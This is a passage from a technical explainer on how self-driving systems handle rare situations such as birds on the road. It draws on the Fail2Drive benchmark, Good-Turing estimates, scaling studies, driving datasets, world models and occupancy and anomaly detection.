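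Their experiments show how hard it is to get networks into that state. They trained networks from scratch on simple pictures, such as coloured digits, with the same layout as the bird grid. Each feature had three values, and each value appeared in the training data with two of its three possible partners. The networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising digits dropped by around 78 per cent on the missing ones. The drop was much smaller for some features, such as a shape's orientation, where it was only 3 per cent.

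More pictures of the same combinations did not solve the problem. In a harder version, each value of one attribute appeared with only one value of the other, as if every pigeon stood and every gull sat. Networks trained on four times as many images still showed drops of 60 to 80 per cent on new combinations. This is partly a shortcut problem, because posture predicts species perfectly in such data, so a network can use either one to identify both.

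Adding combinations helped a great deal. When the training data held less than about a tenth of the possible combinations, the networks did no better than guessing on unseen ones. With between a quarter and three quarters, they got 60 to 80 per cent right, and above three quarters they passed 90 per cent on most of the datasets. The additive arrangement became strong only above three quarters. So two combinations per value are enough for a network that already has the right kind of embedding, but Uselis and colleagues' networks developed one only after training on most of the possible combinations.

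An earlier experiment also separated variety from quantity. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) used photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and realistic computer images of cars, among other data. They held back some pairings of vehicle and viewpoint, then trained networks on increasing numbers of the other pairings while keeping the total number of images fixed. With more pairings, the networks did much better on the ones held back and somewhat worse on the familiar ones. A company that tested only on familiar pairings would therefore conclude that more varied data made its networks worse.

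Madan and colleagues also looked inside the networks, at individual neurons, the small units that each output one number. They scored each neuron on two properties, after scaling its activity to run from 0 to 1:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest)

Here *a* is the neuron's average activity for the category it responds to most, and *b* is its average for all other categories. "Highest" and "lowest" are its activity for the preferred category from the best and worst viewpoints. The square root of the product of the two scores measures how specialised the neuron is.

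Suppose posture replaces viewpoint, and a neuron averages 0.8 for pigeons and 0.2 for other birds, giving it a selectivity of 0.6. If its activity for pigeons stays between 0.7 and 0.9 in every posture, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialisation is 0.69. If its activity is 1.0 for a standing pigeon but only 0.4 for one lying down, its invariance is 0.4 and its specialisation falls to 0.49, although it responds to pigeons just as strongly on average. In the experiments, specialisation rose along with accuracy on the missing pairings, but this correlation doesn't prove that the specialised neurons caused the improvement.

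All these networks started from random weights or were trained on fairly narrow collections. Many current systems build on networks pretrained on huge numbers of images, but even a huge collection can lack many combinations. Uselis and colleagues checked how often pairs of nouns and adjectives occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with captions, and found that most pairs never do. They also tested CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, and DINO, which was trained on images alone. On each dataset, the best pretrained network identified some features in new combinations more than 90 per cent of the time, but no network was reliable on every feature.

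In their follow-up paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that, under common training methods, the additive arrangement is necessary as well as helpful for a classifier to generalise reliably from any adequate set of examples. The directions for different features must also be at right angles, so that a change of posture does not shift the apparent species. They then calculated how much of the variation in real embeddings a sum of parts can reproduce, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pretrained networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Networks with higher scores also handled new combinations better.

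The 97 per cent figure from 2018 is therefore a poor guide to current networks. But pretrained networks still combine familiar features only partly and unevenly, and variety in the data still matters more than volume.

A driver must also predict what a recognised combination will do. A pigeon dragging a wing probably can't fly, but a killdeer, a North American plover, drags a wing to lure predators away from its nest and can still fly. A network could identify both birds and their postures correctly by adding up familiar parts and still wrongly predict whether the bird can fly, because what the posture means depends on the species.

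### Fail2Drive

Whether a car labels an object correctly does not reliably predict how it will drive. It can mistake a deer for a pedestrian and brake correctly, or recognise a lorry and drive into it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested the driving itself in CARLA, a simulator many researchers use, and the test is closed-loop, like Bench2Drive.

Fail2Drive consists of 100 pairs of routes, with an average length of 219 metres. One route in each pair uses an ordinary CARLA scene, of a kind the systems could have met in training. The other has the same road, traffic and destination but one change, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. Because everything else stays fixed, a worse result on the second route is due to the change. The changed scenes fall into 17 new classes, and the rules forbid training on any of them.

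The researchers ran seven learned driving models three times each, and all seven did worse on the changed routes. Success rate, the share of routes that a model finishes in time and without an infraction, fell by an average of 22.8 per cent relative to each model's rate on the original routes. SimLingo's success rate, for example, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6 per cent in relative terms.

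Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models that drove well on the ordinary routes. HiP-AD uses six cameras. SimLingo uses one camera and builds on a network pretrained on images and text. TransFuser++ combines a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every relevant object from the simulator instead of using sensors.

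To compare types of change, they used a score that combines success rate with a second measure, the driving score. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, who tested their own system on the same routes, explain how it works: each route earns the percentage of its length that the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the driving score D and the success rate S:

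combined score = 2 × D × S / (D + S)

On the changed routes, SimLingo had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0, for a combined score of 62.2. The table shows success rates first, then the relative change in the combined score for each type of scene.

| Model | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | New behaviour needed | Steering round changed obstacles | Slowing for changed objects | Ignoring harmless objects |
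|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −46.6% | −27.1% | −5.6% | +4.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −64.2% | −32.2% | −9.0% | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −43.9% | −30.6% | −7.8% | −2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −59.7% | −44.4% | −6.2% | −13.7% |
| Average | 78.4% | 57.7% | −53.6% | −33.6% | −7.2% | −4.4% |

The models did fairly well when only the object had changed and they could use a response they had already learned, such as slowing down. They did much worse when they had to steer round something unfamiliar, and worst when they needed behaviour that was rare or absent in their training. For pigeons, this suggests that a new species may be less of a problem than birds that don't move out of the way.

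### Animals and people in the lane

The animal scenes are closest to the pigeon problem. They replace a pedestrian crossing the road with one of 17 kinds of animal. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, upright legs, such as deer and zebras. HiP-AD sometimes detected such an animal as a pedestrian and drew the bounding box around its legs. Both models often mislabelled or missed pigs, crocodiles and other compact or low animals.

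The learned response carried over to new species depending on their shape, although a pig is no safer to hit than a deer. A pigeon is low, compact and far smaller than a pig, so the car is unlikely to make the same lucky mistake with it. The average fall of 7.2 per cent for this type of scene hides the difference, because it also covers other kinds of change, namely stop signs with stickers and cars that brake without brake lights.

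In another scene, a few pedestrians walk along the car's lane, and the car has to follow slowly or overtake safely. The models often got too close to the pedestrians and hit them when they paused. SimLingo's combined score was 98.5 on the ordinary version and 19.7 on this one, where it collided in 87 per cent of runs. SimLingo can also describe its actions in words, and its descriptions often included a car or a cyclist that was not there. It had slowed down as it would behind a vehicle, which did not work behind people on foot. The text may not be much use in general. On another set of CARLA routes, Ling and colleagues found that generating it improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5 per cent of routes and made it worse on 23.6 per cent.

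A group of pigeons walking along a lane poses a similar task, since the birds move slowly, stop without warning and don't behave like a vehicle. SimLingo's score of 98.5 is for the ordinary version of this scene, which is the same road with nobody on it, so it doesn't show that SimLingo could handle pedestrians.

The same applies to scenes in which lorries, vans or hay bales block the whole road and the car must wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent of its combined score there, and TransFuser++ lost 26.7 per cent. In these cases, the fall of 53.6 per cent for new behaviour reflects both the difficulty of the task and its novelty. Even a system with some practice at waiting behind hay bales might do worse there than on an empty road. The other types of scene more often compare similar situations, such as one parked car with another at an odd angle.

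### The missing cones

CARLA's standard construction site has a large warning sign and a row of traffic cones, and the car has to change lanes to get past. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the site. When they took away the cones but left the sign standing in the road, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0.

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects, including the sign, so the failure occurred when it planned a path, and better sensors would not have prevented it. CARLA's standard construction site always has cones, and the planner had learned to change lanes there in response to the cones instead of the blockage itself.

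PlanT 2.0 failed to avoid an obstacle that lacked the usual cue, but it also swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line that blocked nothing, apparently because a small object in that position resembled a cone. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) explains that the planner was designed to work from a list of objects so that the team could move, add or delete a single one and see how the plan changed.

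TransFuser++, which has to find objects for itself, failed at both perception and planning. It often drew no box around large unfamiliar obstacles in its lane, even though they were clearly visible in the lidar data. On a blocked road, it detected a vehicle correctly and still planned to drive on at full speed. At the roadworks, it relied on the warning sign, and its score dropped from 33.2 to 0 when the sign was removed. SimLingo lost only about a quarter of its score on the altered sites. The three models had learned different cues for the same manoeuvre, so a test that removed only cones would have revealed a failure in just one of them.

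Similarly, a planner that had learned to stop for pigeons only near café tables could drive into a flock on a wide road, even if it received the birds' positions accurate to the centimetre.

### How far the results reach

Fail2Drive is a simulation, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to it. CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, so a model that fails there might behave differently with real cameras. The training data matters more, because CARLA's standard scenes reuse a few objects and layouts, and a model can do very well in training by memorising what a construction site looks like. A company whose cars have passed thousands of real roadworks has much more varied data, so its planner is less likely to depend on one sign. The models in Fail2Drive therefore probably depend more on particular cues than a commercial system would, though how much more is unknown.

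Some of the individual results also rest on few routes. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, so each class has about six, and a single alteration such as removing the cones can have at most a handful. A change from 100 to 0 is unlikely to be noise, but it does not show how often the planner would fail at roadworks in general. Relative changes are unreliable when the starting score is low. UniAD, one of the weaker models, improved by 84 per cent at steering round changed obstacles, but only to a score of 13.

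The success rate of PDMLite-F2D, which follows rules written by programmers, fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent. But the researchers had extended this driver specifically to solve the new scenes, while the learned models had no preparation for them. It also receives true information from the simulator. Its score therefore shows that the routes are solvable, which is what the researchers wanted it for, but not that rules generalise and learning does not. A fair comparison would need a set of rules that nobody had adjusted after seeing the scenes.

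Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) noticed in *RoG-DAgger* that SimLingo's training data contained very few near-collisions, because the expert that produced it seldom got into trouble. They let SimLingo drive on CARLA's public training routes, had an expert program take over around the point of failure, and trained SimLingo further on the expert's driving. Its success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes rose from 55 to 66 per cent without any training on those scenes, though it still failed on about a third of the routes. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from too little practice at getting out of danger rather than from the unfamiliar objects.

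In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the driving networks unchanged and added separate software skills. One skill plans a path round an obstacle from its measured size and the free road beside it, so the same method works for a parked van and a heap of hay. With the added skills, SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive, an older CARLA test, rose from 67 to 89 per cent. Success rates on Fail2Drive also rose, but the final version of the system includes revisions based on its runs there, so Fail2Drive's scenes are no longer new for that version.

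## Can more data use up the supply of new variants?

A scene stops being new once developers have trained a system on it or tuned the system to it, as ROSE-Drive's developers did with Fail2Drive's scenes. A company could try to use up the supply of new variants by recording every kind of pigeon encounter and training on all of them. Whether that can work depends on how many kinds exist and how rare the rare ones are. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. On a chart that ranks kinds by how often they occur, these form a long row of tiny bars to the right of a few tall ones.

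### The chance that the next encounter is new

A company can't list the kinds of encounter it has never recorded, but it can estimate how often its cars will meet one. The method, the Good-Turing estimate, goes back to the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a log holds *N* encounters, and *n₁* kinds appear in it exactly once, then

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ n₁ / N

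We can see why by leaving out each of the *N* encounters in the log in turn and checking whether the rest include another of the same kind. They won't for the *n₁* encounters that are the only ones of their kind, so the next real encounter should be of a new kind about *n₁*/*N* of the time.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 bird encounters, and 200 kinds appear in the log only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter involves a kind not in the log is 200 / 10,000, or 2 per cent. If the fleet meets 1,000 groups of birds a day, about 20 will be of a kind not in the log.

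The estimate covers only how often new kinds turn up, not how dangerous they are. They could all be harmless, or one could be a flock that hides a child. The estimate is also valid only if the next encounter comes from the same mix of situations as the log, which stops being true when the company expands to a city with different birds.

### How fast the unseen share shrinks

More data lowers the 2 per cent, but how fast depends on the shape of the tail. A common assumption is a power law, in which the *i*-th most common kind makes up a share

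pᵢ = c / iᵃ

of all encounters. Here *c* is a constant, and the exponent *a*, which must be above 1 if the list of kinds has no end, sets how quickly the kinds become rarer.

The chance that *N* independent encounters include none of kind *i* is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−N·pᵢ). A kind that should have turned up five times is missing with a probability of 0.7 per cent, while a kind that should have turned up a tenth of a time is missing with a probability of 90 per cent. The border between seen and unseen kinds therefore lies near pᵢ = 1/N. Setting c / kᵃ = 1/N gives the rank of the border:

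k = (c × N)^(1/a)

The unseen share is about the sum of all the shares beyond rank *k*, which is close to c × k^(1−a) / (a − 1). Putting in the value of *k* gives

unseen share ∝ N^(−(1 − 1/a))

For *a* = 2 the unseen share falls with the square root of the data, so a tenfold cut needs a hundred times as many encounters. The invented fleet would need a million encounters to get from 2 per cent to 0.2, and 100 million to get to 0.02. Other exponents give very different answers:

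| Exponent *a* | Unseen share falls as | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | N^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times as much |
| 1.5 | N^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | N^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 3 | N^(−2/3) | about 32 times as much |

A company can't easily tell which row applies to it, because the exponent describes the rarest kinds, and the company's log has the least information about those. The power law is also an assumption. If the number of kinds were limited, the unseen share would eventually fall much faster than in the table.

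A growing fleet can also meet more new kinds each day even as each encounter becomes less likely to involve one. If *a* is 2 and the company multiplies both its log and its daily encounters by 100, the chance that an encounter involves a new kind falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent. But the cars now meet 100,000 groups of birds a day instead of 1,000, so they meet new kinds about 200 times a day instead of 20.

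### What counts as a kind

All these figures depend on how finely the company divides encounters into kinds. Dividing them too finely or too coarsely gives an estimate that doesn't help anyone decide whether the car is ready. If the company treats every difference in number, spacing, species or light as a new kind, almost every encounter is the only one of its kind, and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. If it puts all of them under "birds on the road", the estimate is zero.

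A more useful rule is to put two encounters in the same kind if a system trained on one also handles the other correctly. The number of kinds then depends on the system as well as on what appears in the street, and a system that generalises well has fewer kinds to learn. Suppose 150 of the fleet's 200 single cases differ from a common kind only in their lighting. A network that has learned to ignore lighting would not count these as new, so 50 single cases remain and the estimate is 0.5 per cent. With *a* = 2, a company without such a network would need 16 times as much data to reach the same estimate.

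In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) reached the same exponent for a linear model, which adds up one learned number for each feature present in an example. They assumed that feature frequencies follow a power law. Their upper limit on the model's error shrinks as N^(−(1 − 1/a)), apart from a logarithmic factor. The kinds in their proof are single features rather than whole scenes, because a linear model that has learned two features separately can also handle them together. Since there are far fewer features than combinations of features, such a model has far fewer kinds to learn.

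They also tested this with neural networks that had to add up three handwritten digits. The training data contained few nines, and most of the test cases were combinations that were not in it. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results was still accurate, while one that processed all three images together did much worse. Like the experiments by Uselis and colleagues, this suggests that the amount of data a network needs depends heavily on how it represents its input.

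### Why a single example is worth memorising

Many of the kinds of object in a log appear only once, and any one of these examples might be a mistake or a freak event. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a network usually still has to memorise such examples to reach the best possible accuracy.

Feldman treats each category as a mixture of subgroups. Images of birds, for instance, include many species, seen from different angles, in foliage or against the sky. The learner has no advance information about how common each subgroup is, and it may be unable to label a subgroup correctly until it has trained on one example from it.

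Suppose the log of 10,000 encounters contains one bittern, a brown heron that freezes when alarmed. If bitterns make up one encounter in 10,000, the next million will include about 100 of them, and learning from the single example is worthwhile. If they make up one in ten million, the example is almost useless. One example isn't enough to tell which rate is right. But ignoring all such examples would mean losing the useful ones, and in a long-tailed distribution the kinds of object they show together make up a considerable share of future encounters.

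An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network labels it correctly when the training data includes it, minus the probability when the data leaves it out. If a network labels the bittern correctly in 95 of 100 training runs with its picture and in 10 of 100 without it, the score is 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

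In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 subgroups, the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the learner sees 50,000 samples. About 17 per cent of the samples are the only one from their subgroup. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 17 per cent of new cases therefore come from subgroups the learner has not seen. With ten equally common categories, a guess on one of these cases is wrong nine times out of ten, so even the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15 per cent. A learner that fails to fit the single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

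For rare birds, this means developers should be careful with anything that limits memorisation. Feldman names regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training, and compression, which makes a finished network smaller. Both can reduce accuracy more on rare subgroups than on common ones. Developers have a reason to compress a car's network, because it has to run on a small computer and answer within a fraction of a second.

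The argument has limits. The learner in Feldman's basic model often can't infer a new subgroup's label from the others, so the model leaves out much of a good network's ability to generalise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Memorising is also safer for classifying an object than for predicting its behaviour. A bittern is always a bird, but if the only goose in the log flew off, a network that memorised that outcome would make a poor forecast for a goose that stays.

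### How many animals do driving datasets hold?

Public driving datasets contain very few animals. According to *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the dataset's counts, nuScenes has 1,166,187 labelled three-dimensional boxes, of which 493,322 are cars and 787 are animals. All animals together make up 0.07 per cent of the boxes, and birds have no separate class.

The number of different animals is smaller still. At two labels per second, one dog that stays in view throughout a 20-second scene accounts for about 40 boxes, so 787 boxes could in theory come from only 20 animals. The true number is probably higher, since few animals stay in view that long, but it is still too small to support any conclusion about how a network handles unusual animals.

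Researchers then often remove the animals. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The ten classes left for its object detection test do not include animals, wheelchairs, pushchairs or ambulances. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) left animals out of the related nuImages collection because they are so rare. *DrivIng* (2026) has an animal category but excludes it from its own detection test for the same reason. Each decision makes sense, because a score based on a handful of animals would be mostly noise, but it means a detector can top the ranking without detecting a single animal.

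*Waymo Open Dataset* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a public collection of 100,000 camera images in which annotators assigned every pixel to one of 28 categories, including separate ones for birds and ground animals. The annotators also gave most vehicles and people an identity that stays the same from image to image, but they did not do this for birds. A network can therefore learn from these labels which pixels show birds, but not how to tell which pigeon in a flock is which from one image to the next.

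Rare categories take up very little of this collection too. *Hard-Region Supervision* (Yang, 2026) points out that ten of the 28 categories together hold 0.175 per cent of the labelled pixels. To get more out of rare examples, developers can show a network images with rare categories more often, or cut out a rare object and paste it into other images. They can also multiply the loss by (1 − p)^γ, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer and γ is a number they choose. With γ = 2, a bird recognised with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and a bird recognised with a probability of 0.3 has a weight of 0.49, so training concentrates on the more difficult bird.

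Yang trained a second network with an extra loss on the regions that the first one got wrong. This and some changes to how the networks' outputs are combined raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 56.8 to 60.8 per cent and won Waymo's competition. Such methods make better use of the recorded birds but can't supply a species or reaction that nobody recorded.

Companies have far larger private collections, though most of what they record is of little use. Tech Brew quotes Laura Major, chief executive of Motional, the robotaxi company that publishes nuScenes, as saying that less than 1 per cent of its fleet's data is helpful. Motional built a search system to find that data automatically. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) is a public collection of 4,021 difficult scenes, about 12 hours in all. Each scene is of a type that occurs less than 0.03 per cent of the time. If that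 percentage refers to driving time, collecting one hour of any one type takes more than 3,300 hours of driving.

### What the scaling studies measured

Scaling studies measure how performance improves as models get larger and train on more data. The largest public one for driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, to train 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million weights. Each model received five seconds of recorded positions and speeds, along with the road layout and traffic lights, and predicted the next 11 seconds.

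The loss fell steadily as the researchers spent more computing power *C* on training, and it followed the formula

loss = m × C^(−b) + floor

where *m* and *b* are constants. For the best result, a tenfold increase in computing power should go into a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is that most driving data shows uninteresting things, such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

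The formula fitted much better with the floor than without it, but the study does not establish what causes the floor. It might be the part of traffic that nobody can predict, in which case more data will not lower it. It might also come from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples, or the simplified input, which contained positions but no images.

Baniodeh and colleagues also let the models drive in a simulator, where failures fell as computing power increased. A scenario counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. The result is encouraging because earlier research had often found that better predictions on recordings did not lead to better driving. But counting failures this way also penalises caution, since a model that stopped for pigeons when the human had driven on towards them could fail for lack of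 progress.

The study has no separate score for rare events or animals. The models predicted the paths of only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so they made no forecasts for birds. The scenarios for the driving test came from a search for interesting and varied cases, but the result is a single count of failures. A steady fall in that count could mean that the models were handling more rare events or just that they were getting better at junctions.

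In a side result, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users around Waymo's cars and had the models predict the path of the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of other road users' movements were as useful for training as two or three miles of the safety drivers' own driving. A car can therefore collect examples of how other drivers approach pigeons. Waymo's sensors recorded all of this data, however, and footage from other sources may be less useful.

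Two other studies divided their results into finer categories. Naumann and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, looked separately at keeping in lane, changing lanes and turning, but these are manoeuvres, not hazards. Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, came closer to measuring rare cases. They sorted about 30,000 hours of driving into 23 types of scenario and found that adding examples of selected rare types was more efficient than adding data at random.

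That result gives companies a good reason to search their recordings for pigeons that stayed put, but it depends on somebody having named the type beforehand. The Good-Turing estimate concerns types that nobody has seen, so nobody can search for them by name.

### Koopman against Wayve

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts that data collection will ever be enough. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares it to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample almost certainly contains no winner, even though the grand prize matters more than all the small ones. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile, and a company's data may contain few or none of the situations that lead to them.

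Koopman also counts new combinations of familiar things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if somebody is leaning on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman concludes that there are too many such cases to catch them all, and that robotaxis will need remote human helpers for a long time. For this to work, the car has to notice when it needs help, which networks are bad at because they tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

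Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Wayve, starts from much the same premise. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that training data will never include every experience. Unlimited data would reduce driving to little more than looking up the answer in a table, but he considers that neither affordable nor technically possible. Yet he draws the opposite conclusion, that a network trained on sufficiently varied data can handle situations it has never seen. Wayve's data comes from many countries, vehicles and sets of sensors, and Kendall reports that journalists rode in a Nissan with Wayve's software in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there.

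The two agree that nobody can record everything, but they disagree about how much a good network can infer about one situation from others, and so about how coarse the kinds can be. Koopman's claim that there are practically infinitely many edge cases doesn't settle this, because a power law with *a* = 3 also has infinitely many kinds, yet the unseen share shrinks quickly. Evidence that the unseen share stays large for the best current systems would support Koopman.

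Koopman's definition makes such evidence hard to collect. He counts any mistake by a car with working equipment as an edge case, on the grounds that its training must have been insufficient. This keeps companies from excusing a failure as a rare event, but it also means that no failure could count against the theory.

The Tokyo example is weak evidence for Wayve's side. It shows that a system can adapt to a new city and vehicle within months, but most of a drive through Tokyo is ordinary traffic, and a demonstration for journalists is too short to include many rare events. Kendall also does not say how much Japanese data Wayve added during those four months. A better test would count how often the system handled hazards missing from its data, in a sample that Wayve did not choose.

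Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, takes a position between the two. In the Tech Brew article, he compares collecting edge cases to playing Pokémon and says that it works badly because the tail of rare cases is so long. He favours a system that reasons about how people behave, which he thinks needs far less data than the hundreds of millions of miles required to drive by rote memory.

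### Manufactured data

If a company can't record enough rare scenes, it can make them. In a conventional simulator such as CARLA, programmers build the objects and write the rules for how they move. A generative world model learns from video how scenes look and change, then produces new video on request. Wayve's first world model, in 2018, generated images of 30 by 3 pixels, according to Kendall. Its current one, GAIA, produces matching video for several cameras, and engineers can specify what should be in the scene. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* lists near-collisions, sudden cut-ins and unpredictable pedestrians among the scenes Wayve uses it to create.

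Waymo announced its own generator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model by Google DeepMind, and produces lidar data as well as camera images. One of Waymo's examples is an encounter with an elephant. Waymo's cars have presumably not recorded many elephants, so the animal's appearance must come largely from the wider range of video used to train Genie 3.

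The main strength of these generators is recombination. From 29 elements (8 streets, 6 kinds of light, 10 groups of birds and 5 reactions), a company can make 8 × 6 × 10 × 5 = 2,400 scenes. This sort of variety helped the networks of Uselis and colleagues. It can also stop a network from relying on a shortcut such as the café tables, if the company generates the combinations that its recordings lack. Kendall likewise describes generated data as recombining and magnifying real data without replacing it.

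How much this improves driving is less clear. RoG-DAgger's extra practice helped SimLingo on Fail2Drive, but both the practice and the test were in the CARLA simulator. Ingenia describes GAIA's purpose but gives no measured gain, and Kendall says only that such methods can greatly improve data efficiency. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a driving system, one with generated scenes and one without, and compare them on real recordings of birds that did not move. Developers can also edit recorded scenes and fine-tune a pretrained model on the edited versions.

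The main objection to generated data is that the generator has its own training distribution. If nearly all the pigeons in its training videos fly off when a car comes close, it will tend to generate pigeons that fly off, perhaps even when an engineer has asked for birds that stay. It may also have learned to associate café tables with birds that stay, and add tables the engineer didn't ask for. A driving system trained on these videos would then learn the same shortcut from many more examples.

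In generated video, mistakes in movement are more dangerous than mistakes in appearance. A pigeon with slightly wrong feathers probably does little harm, since a network should ignore such details. But suppose the generated pigeons take off as early as the cowbirds in DeVault's first experiment, whereas the real pigeons in the second let the truck come much closer. A planner trained on the generated birds would predict that the road will clear much earlier than it does, even though the video could look realistic to everyone who checked it.

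The same problem is easier to see in a conventional simulator, because a programmer has to specify when the birds take off. If they always take off when the car is 15 metres away, the planner can learn to rely on that distance. The programmer can instead pick a random distance for each bird, from 40 metres down to zero, and have some birds never leave. A planner that does well in all these scenes can't rely on a fixed distance and has to watch whether the birds are moving. This works even if nobody knows how real pigeons behave, as long as the range is wide enough to include their real behaviour.

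Random behaviour can also make the planner too cautious, however. If half of the simulated pigeons refuse to leave when almost all real ones fly, the planner may learn to brake for every flock, and a car that brakes needlessly in traffic can be hit from behind. To decide how often simulated birds should stay, the company needs to know how often real ones do, which it can only learn on real roads. The Good-Turing estimate also needs data from real roads. A million generated encounters can make a system better, but the company can't add them to *N*, because they are not a sample of what its cars will meet.

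## Can a car avoid an object that it cannot name?

Whatever data a company records or generates, its cars will still meet objects that fit none of their categories. To steer round such an object, a car must detect it but doesn't need to name it. Engineers have three main ways to detect objects without a fixed list of categories: measuring which parts of space are filled, flagging parts of an image that look unfamiliar, and comparing parts of an image with words.

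### Mapping filled space

A lidar pulse that comes back from a point 20 cm above the road has hit something, whatever it is. The space between the car and that point must be empty, because the pulse passed through it. An occupancy map shows which parts of the space around the car are filled.

An occupancy network predicts such a map. Developers divide the space around the car into small cubes, and the network outputs the probability that each cube is filled. Most training labels come from lidar instead of human annotators. Software lines up many scans from a recording, corrects for the car's own movement, and marks a cube as filled if pulses ended in it and as empty if they passed through it. It leaves out cubes that no pulse reached. Nobody has to identify the object in a cube, because the label records only whether the cube is filled. The network receives the camera images from a single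 moment, sometimes with one lidar scan, and learns to reproduce the map. The loss for each cube is −ln(p) if the cube is filled and −ln(1 − p) if it is empty, where p is the network's probability that it is filled.

Small objects have little influence on this loss. Suppose the map covers 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres, in cubes 40 cm wide. That makes 640,000 cubes, and a pigeon takes up part of one. A network that misses every pigeon therefore has almost the same average loss as one that finds them all. The bottom layer of cubes also contains the road surface, so a crouching bird or a flattened box may lie in a cube that the road already fills. Smaller cubes help, but halving their width multiplies their number by eight.

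The labels for small objects are also poor. Suppose a lidar spreads 128 beams evenly over 45 degrees vertically, so that neighbouring beams are 0.35 degrees apart. A pigeon 25 cm tall spans 0.48 degrees at 30 metres, so one or two beams hit it. At 60 metres it spans 0.24 degrees, and the beams miss it about a third of the time. The beams can miss a thin object, such as a chain across a driveway, at much shorter distances. Combining scans fills in the shape of a parked bicycle, but a walking pigeon changes position from one scan to the next, so its few returns end up in several cubes. Developers can correct this for cars and pedestrians by following their labelled boxes from scan to scan, but birds seldom have them.

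An accurate map also helps only if the planner uses it. In Fail2Drive, two models hit obstacles that were clearly visible to lidar or whose exact positions they had received.

### Scoring the unfamiliar

Anomaly detection uses a network that assigns a category to every pixel of an image, then scores how unfamiliar each pixel is. The simplest anomaly score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. The invented flock from the closed-set example had the scores 1.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0, so its highest probability was 52 per cent and its anomaly score was 0.48. A pixel that the network assigns to "car" with 99 per cent probability has an anomaly score of 0.01. The system flags every pixel whose anomaly score is above some threshold.

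This method misses some unfamiliar objects, because the anomaly score stays at 0.48 even if all four of the flock's scores are lower by the same amount. Another measure, the energy, keeps the information that the softmax discards:

energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

High energy means that no category scored well. A clear view of a car, with scores of 0, 9, 0 and 1, has an energy of −9.0. The flock has an energy of −2.7, and lowering all its scores by 10 raises that to 7.3. But ordinary training with cross-entropy loss does not require unfamiliar things to score low on every category, so some developers paste unrelated objects into street photographs and train the network to give those pixels a high energy.

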